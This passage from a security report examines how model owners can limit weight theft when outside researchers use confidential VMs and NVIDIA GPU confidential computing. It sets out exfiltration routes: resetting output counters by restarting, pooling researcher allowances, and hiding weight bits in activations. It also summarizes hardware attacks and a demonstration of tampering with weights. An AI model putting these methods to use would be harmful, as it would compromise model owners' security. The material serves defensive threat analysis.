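If the owner cannot be sure what an output contains, they can still limit its size. Suppose the owner lets the researcher receive at most 10 MB per day in total. Sending the 140 GB model would then take 14,000 days, or 38 years. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model would still take nearly 10 years to send, and by then it would probably have little value.

The same limit restricts honest research. These figures are for Llama 2 70B and assume 2 bytes per number, or about 4 bytes per token for text.

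| What the researcher takes away | Size | Time at 10 MB per day |
|---|---|---|
| One trained probe or steering vector | 16 KB | About 2 minutes |
| Answers to 1,000 prompts, 500 tokens each | 2 MB | 5 hours |
| Activations of one layer for 1,000 tokens | 16 MB | 1.6 days |
| A small fine-tuning adapter | 84 MB | 8.4 days |
| Activations of all 80 layers for 1,000 tokens | 1.3 GB | 131 days |
| A full gradient, or the fully fine-tuned model | 140 GB | 38 years |

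An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that fine-tuning produces without changing the original weights. The adapter in the table adds two thin rank-16 matrices to each of two large matrices in every layer.

Based on the table, it seems better to do the heavy computation inside and export only what the researcher learns from it. A probe trained on a million tokens of activations is still only 16 KB. Fine-tuning can work the same way. The researcher supplies training examples, the owner's software trains the model, and the researcher then queries the fine-tuned model without taking a copy. The researcher loses little, because an adapter does not work without the original model. But if the researcher wrote the training code, even an 84 MB adapter could contain part of the original weights.

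The model's CVM has to enforce the daily limit by counting what it sends, because a researcher with root in their own CVM can switch off any firewall there, and a dishonest host operator could route the researcher's traffic anywhere. Alternatively, the owner can lock down the researcher's CVM as well, let activations flow freely between the two CVMs, and count only what leaves the pair. This allows much richer research, but the researcher gives up root access.

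The host can also restart the model's CVM, which resets any counter held in memory. If a restart took 10 minutes, a host working with the researcher could get 144 new allowances a day, or 1.44 GB, and extract the whole model in 97 days. Storing the counter on the server's disk would not help, because the host could restore an older copy. The owner's key server should keep the count instead, since the CVM has to request the key from it after every restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when someone needs to load the weights. Either practice would reveal the 144 restarts to the owner on the first day.

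The count should also include a total for the model across all researchers. A hundred researchers with 10 MB a day each could together take the 140 GB in 140 days, or the compressed version in 35. An intruder who had broken into the system that manages their accounts could do the same without any researcher's cooperation.

No practical limit on output size protects small secrets. The 32-byte decryption key fits into any output, so the owner should delete it from the CVM before any researcher code starts. A description of the architecture fits into a few kilobytes, and the techniques behind a model may not take much more to describe.

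### Having a person check the output

An owner can also have someone review each output before releasing it. This works well for a page of test scores, because the reviewer can see whether the numbers are plausible and whether the researcher needs that many decimal places. At 10 KB per day, leaking the model would take 38,000 years.

Human review does not work for large outputs. At 250 words per minute, reading 10 MB of text takes more than 100 hours, and nobody can tell by eye whether a list of activations is genuine. A malicious program could also return real activations but replace the last two of the 16 bits in each number with data from the weights. The values would barely change, but one vector of 8,192 numbers would carry 2 KB of hidden data. Under the daily 10 MB limit, the program could smuggle out 1.25 MB per day. Copying the whole model at that rate would take about 300 years,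 so the size limit still provides most of the protection.

Rounding helps more than inspection here, because it discards the last bits before the data leaves. The owner can also rerun an approved experiment with their own code and compare the results. This would reveal altered numbers if the computation gives exactly the same result each time.

RAND's two highest security levels are meant to protect the most valuable models from well-resourced, state-backed thieves. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND recommends that code inside the enclave at these levels be specified in advance, audited and signed by the owner. This rules out letting a researcher type new commands beside the weights, but a researcher can still send requests from a separate CVM to audited software, as long as the software treats the requests strictly as data.

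## How much independent testing has been done

Researchers have published far fewer flaws in NVIDIA's confidential mode than in Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The GPU may be harder to attack, but outsiders have also examined it much less.

### Reviews of the CPUs

Google sells CVMs to its cloud customers, so it has its own reasons to check that the processors they run on are secure. It has reviewed AMD's and Intel's designs with the manufacturers' help and published the results.

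Google's review of the security processor in AMD's Milan chips appeared in May 2022. Forshaw (2022), of Google's vulnerability-research team Project Zero, writes that AMD gave the reviewers source code and production chips. Google (2022) says only that the review took "multiple months". The team read the code by hand, attacked the hardware and wrote fuzzers, programs that send software malformed input to make it fail. It found 19 issues, including misused cryptography and memory corruption, and AMD fixed them. In a bulletin from the same month, AMD (2022) also credits review work with Microsoft and Oracle.

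*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes nine months of work before TDX went on general sale. The reviewers considered 81 possible attack vectors and confirmed 10 vulnerabilities, and their work led to 5 precautionary changes. The worst flaw was in the code that starts TDX, which mishandled interrupts as it returned control to untrusted software. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code with TDX's privileges and compromise every CVM on the machine. Intel fixed the flaws before release.

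Even this review had large gaps. Intel supplied design documents and the source code of the main TDX software, but no test machines, hardware designs or microcode. It also withheld the source code of MCHECK, which verifies the memory configuration during start-up. A flaw in MCHECK could compromise everything after it. Aktas and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their review therefore rest on trust. Intel later published the code they had reviewed. AMD has published source code for SEV too, according to T0@st, a news editor at TechPowerUp.

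Two more reviews covered TDX 1.5, which added features such as moving a running CVM to another server. Intel reports that Microsoft's researchers found six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's central guarantee that a guest's data stays private and unaltered. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's second review, which found flaws including one that let a malicious host switch a CVM into debug mode during a move and read its entire decrypted state. According to CRN's *Intel*, this could happen after the CVM had passed attestation, when an owner might already have released the weights.

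| Review | Access | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and AMD, 2022 | Source code and production chips | "Multiple months" | 19 issues |
| Google and Intel, 2023 | Source code of the main TDX software; no test machines or microcode | 9 months | 10 vulnerabilities, 5 precautionary changes |
| Microsoft and Intel | Most of the TDX code and specifications | Ended with two weeks on site | 6 vulnerabilities, 15 recommendations |
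| Google and Intel, 2026 | TDX 1.5 code | 5 months | 5 vulnerabilities, 35 lesser findings |

All four reviews found flaws that the manufacturers had missed, but they did not find every flaw. AMD has since fixed another, reported by Google researchers, that could have let an attacker load malicious microcode and remove SEV's protection.

University researchers have published many more attacks. Gu and colleagues list 12 publications from 2022 to 2026 on security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. Two are Google's first reviews. The list is a sample and omits TEE.fail, StackWarp and several other recent attacks.

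### Security studies of GPU-CC

A limited search found only three outside studies that tested GPU-CC or its attestation, and one survey that analyzed its risks without testing it. Other studies may exist.

| Study | What it examined | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Start-up, firewall, attestation and data paths of one H100 | Firmware internals, CUDA's code, links between GPUs |
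| CENSUS | Attestation and key release with H100s and TDX on Google Cloud | The GPU's internal protections |
| Chuang and colleagues | Whether a forged CPU report could be paired with another computer's GPU report | Flaws in the GPU itself |
| Wang and Oswald | Possible attacks, based on published designs and earlier research | Experiments on the H100's confidential mode |

Only the first of these is a broad study of how GPU-CC works. The study's 2025 and 2026 papers overlap, so they should not count as two independent confirmations.

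Other security research covers related topics. zkSecurity audited software that runs containers in CVMs, and Sardar's team analyzed the network protocol that delivers secrets to them. Researchers have also attacked NVIDIA GPUs in ordinary mode and continue to publish new work, such as *Migraine*, a 2026 attack between MIG instances cited by Nazaraliyev and colleagues. These attacks suggest what to test in confidential mode, but do not show what would happen there.

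At least twelve papers measure or try to improve the performance of GPU-CC, compared with three experimental security studies. Gu and colleagues cite six of the performance papers. The others include those by Zhu and colleagues, Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, and Chrapek and colleagues.

Performance papers often describe security features without testing them. For instance, Chrapek and colleagues state that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts both its HBM and its NVLink traffic. But in 2025 they could not find a cloud company that offered the B100 in confidential mode. They could not evaluate either feature, so their statement is not independent evidence that Blackwell encrypts its HBM.

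### Why GPU-CC is hard to test

The most obvious obstacle to independent testing is the lack of documentation. Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's overviews show the three security processors in diagrams but barely explain what they do. The firmware and CUDA are also closed-source, and most control registers are undocumented. Wang and Oswald report the same problem across GPU research, where teams often have to reverse-engineer basic features before they can attack them.

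Access to hardware is another problem. A researcher can rent a confidential H100, but the cloud company controls the hypervisor. The researcher can therefore test the system from inside the CVM but cannot test attacks from a dishonest host. Gu and colleagues avoided this by using their own server, with two AMD processors and eight H100s.

Many researchers instead work on cheaper cards. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims reports attacks on the RTX A6000 and the RTX 3060 consumer gaming card, neither of which supports GPU-CC.

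Even an expensive server may lack the features a researcher wants to study. The IBM team's platform, for example, did not support the multi-GPU mode or Trusted I/O.

Test results also go out of date. The team tested driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, while NVIDIA used 595.71.05 for its performance tests in 2026. Judging by the driver's code, Blackwell can start the GPU System Processor (GSP) through SEC2, whereas Hopper starts it through the FSP. A test of Hopper's boot sequence may therefore miss a flaw in Blackwell's.

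Some useful hardware research can be done without an H100, as a recent experiment shows. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher known as Kate attacked a cryptocurrency-mining card that contains the same chip as the A100. She briefly disturbed the chip's power supply during start-up and burned fuses that NVIDIA had locked, which restored memory and compute units that NVIDIA had disabled at the factory.

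The H100 also stores its private identity key in fuses. Kate's attack shows that one person could defeat a fuse lock on the previous generation. It does not show that anyone can steal the H100's key, because the attack wrote to fuses and did not read a secret from them, and Hopper may have better defenses. Researchers should try the same method on an H100.

### What outsiders have not examined

None of the studies above tests the following parts of GPU-CC directly.

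| Part | Closest outside evidence |
|---|---|
| CUDA's encryption of weights | Speed tests that indicate encryption in both directions |
| Internals of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 firmware | Messages between the driver and the firmware, plus patents |
| NVLink encryption on Blackwell | A user's report that the mode runs on eight B200s |
| Firewalls between GPUs in Protected PCIe | A description by an operator who uses the mode |
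| Writes to the registers left open to the host | A scan that only read them |
| Memory erasure when the GPU resets | Driver code that erases memory during normal operation |
| Side channels in CC-On mode | Timing of control transfers on one H100 |
| Rubin's protections | None; the public information is mostly announcements |

The first three gaps matter most for weights, because CUDA handles the weights during loading, the firmware protects them afterwards, and models too large for one GPU depend on the links between GPUs.

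### What NVIDIA offers instead

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its GPU kernel drivers and of nvTrust, a set of tools for configuring and attesting confidential GPUs. Outsiders can therefore check how the driver derives session keys and how the local verifier evaluates a GPU's report. Intel and AMD have gone further by releasing some of the privileged code that enforces isolation on their CPUs.

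NVIDIA's security team also acts on reports from outsiders. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw, found by the security company Lava, that let attackers crash an NVIDIA monitoring tool over the internet without logging in. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and published a bulletin on 28 July 2026. The tool is not part of GPU-CC.

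NVIDIA has been less receptive to side-channel reports and decided that at least two of them did not describe security issues. It may never publish a bulletin for a leak outside its threat model, so the number of bulletins is a poor measure of how many weaknesses researchers have found.

NVIDIA also tests its products internally. It writes that it rigorously evaluates the management controllers in its DGX H100 servers, including parts from other companies. This testing is useful, but GPU-CC is supposed to protect the weights even from someone who controls the management controller.

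The search behind this comparison did not cover certifications or commissioned audits, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA has any for GPU-CC. If it does, a buyer should ask to see the full report and ask who paid for it and which hardware and firmware versions it covers. Scope matters because a certificate for an encryption module, for example, would not show that the firewall around GPU memory works.

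The closest recent example of outside testing with NVIDIA's involvement is a project with Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security products. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced on 29 October that NVIDIA had "partnered with" the company to show how an attack on a server could change a model's behavior.

Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes the attack, which took less than a minute. The attacker first gains access to the server's management controller or its data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles networking and other data-center tasks. If certain protections are off, the attacker can use the DPU to read and change the server's memory. Eclypsium altered a model's weights this way, and in one case the chatbot told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

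NVIDIA told CNN that the research contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. A DPU should not be able to access a CVM's private memory, so the demonstration is not evidence that GPU-CC is flawed or that it would withstand a determined attack.

Eclypsium also has a business relationship with NVIDIA. In December 2025, it announced that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a program for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). It is unclear who paid for the October project. A buyer should not treat the project as an independent audit of NVIDIA's hardware, although the relationship does not make the findings wrong.

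### What the absence of breaks shows

We found no published study in which researchers extracted weights from a GPU in CC-On mode by breaking the GPU's own protections. How reassuring this is depends on how likely researchers were to find and publish a serious flaw if one existed.

The absence of published breaks in GPU-CC is weak evidence that it has no serious flaw, because few people have tested it and much of the system was closed to them. As an illustration, suppose an owner starts out 80% sure that a new system has a serious flaw. If a thorough review would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean result should lower the owner's estimate to 44%. If the testing had only a 10% chance of finding it, which is closer to the situation with GPU-CC, a clean result should lower the estimate only to 78%.

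Reviewers of AMD and Intel CPUs found flaws every time they got source code. NVIDIA's firmware performs similarly difficult tasks, so a comparable review would probably find flaws there too. Gu and colleagues found at least a minor weakness in each of the five data paths they could examine, although none exposed the weights.

A more favorable explanation is also possible: the host has fewer opportunities to interfere with a GPU than with a CPU. A CPU runs the host's software and the CVM on the same chip, often with shared caches, and the hypervisor decides when the CVM runs. Several attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX exploit this by interrupting the CVM at chosen moments or running it one instruction at a time. In GPU-CC, one CVM normally has the whole GPU, so no other customer runs code on the chip, and the CVM's own driver sends the work.

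This simpler arrangement probably rules out many attacks that work on CPUs. It does not protect against mistakes in the firmware, the encryption code or the boot process, the parts outsiders have found hardest to examine. GPU-CC's reliance on older software makes such mistakes more likely.

Any lack of attacks on the GPU may also partly reflect how much easier it is to attack the CPU. TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation by forging the CPU's report, without breaking the GPU, and a thief would also target the CPU. If Intel and AMD strengthen their processors, more researchers may turn to the GPU.

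Egan says in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* that companies are developing these protections "with limited input from the broader security community". She works for Deep Science Ventures, a venture firm that may have a commercial interest in new security technology, but the small number of studies supports her criticism. The most useful next step would be for NVIDIA to give an outside team its firmware and CUDA source code, test machines with Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, and permission to publish the results. Large cloud companies are well placed to ask for this, since Google and Microsoft have already got similar access from CPU manufacturers.
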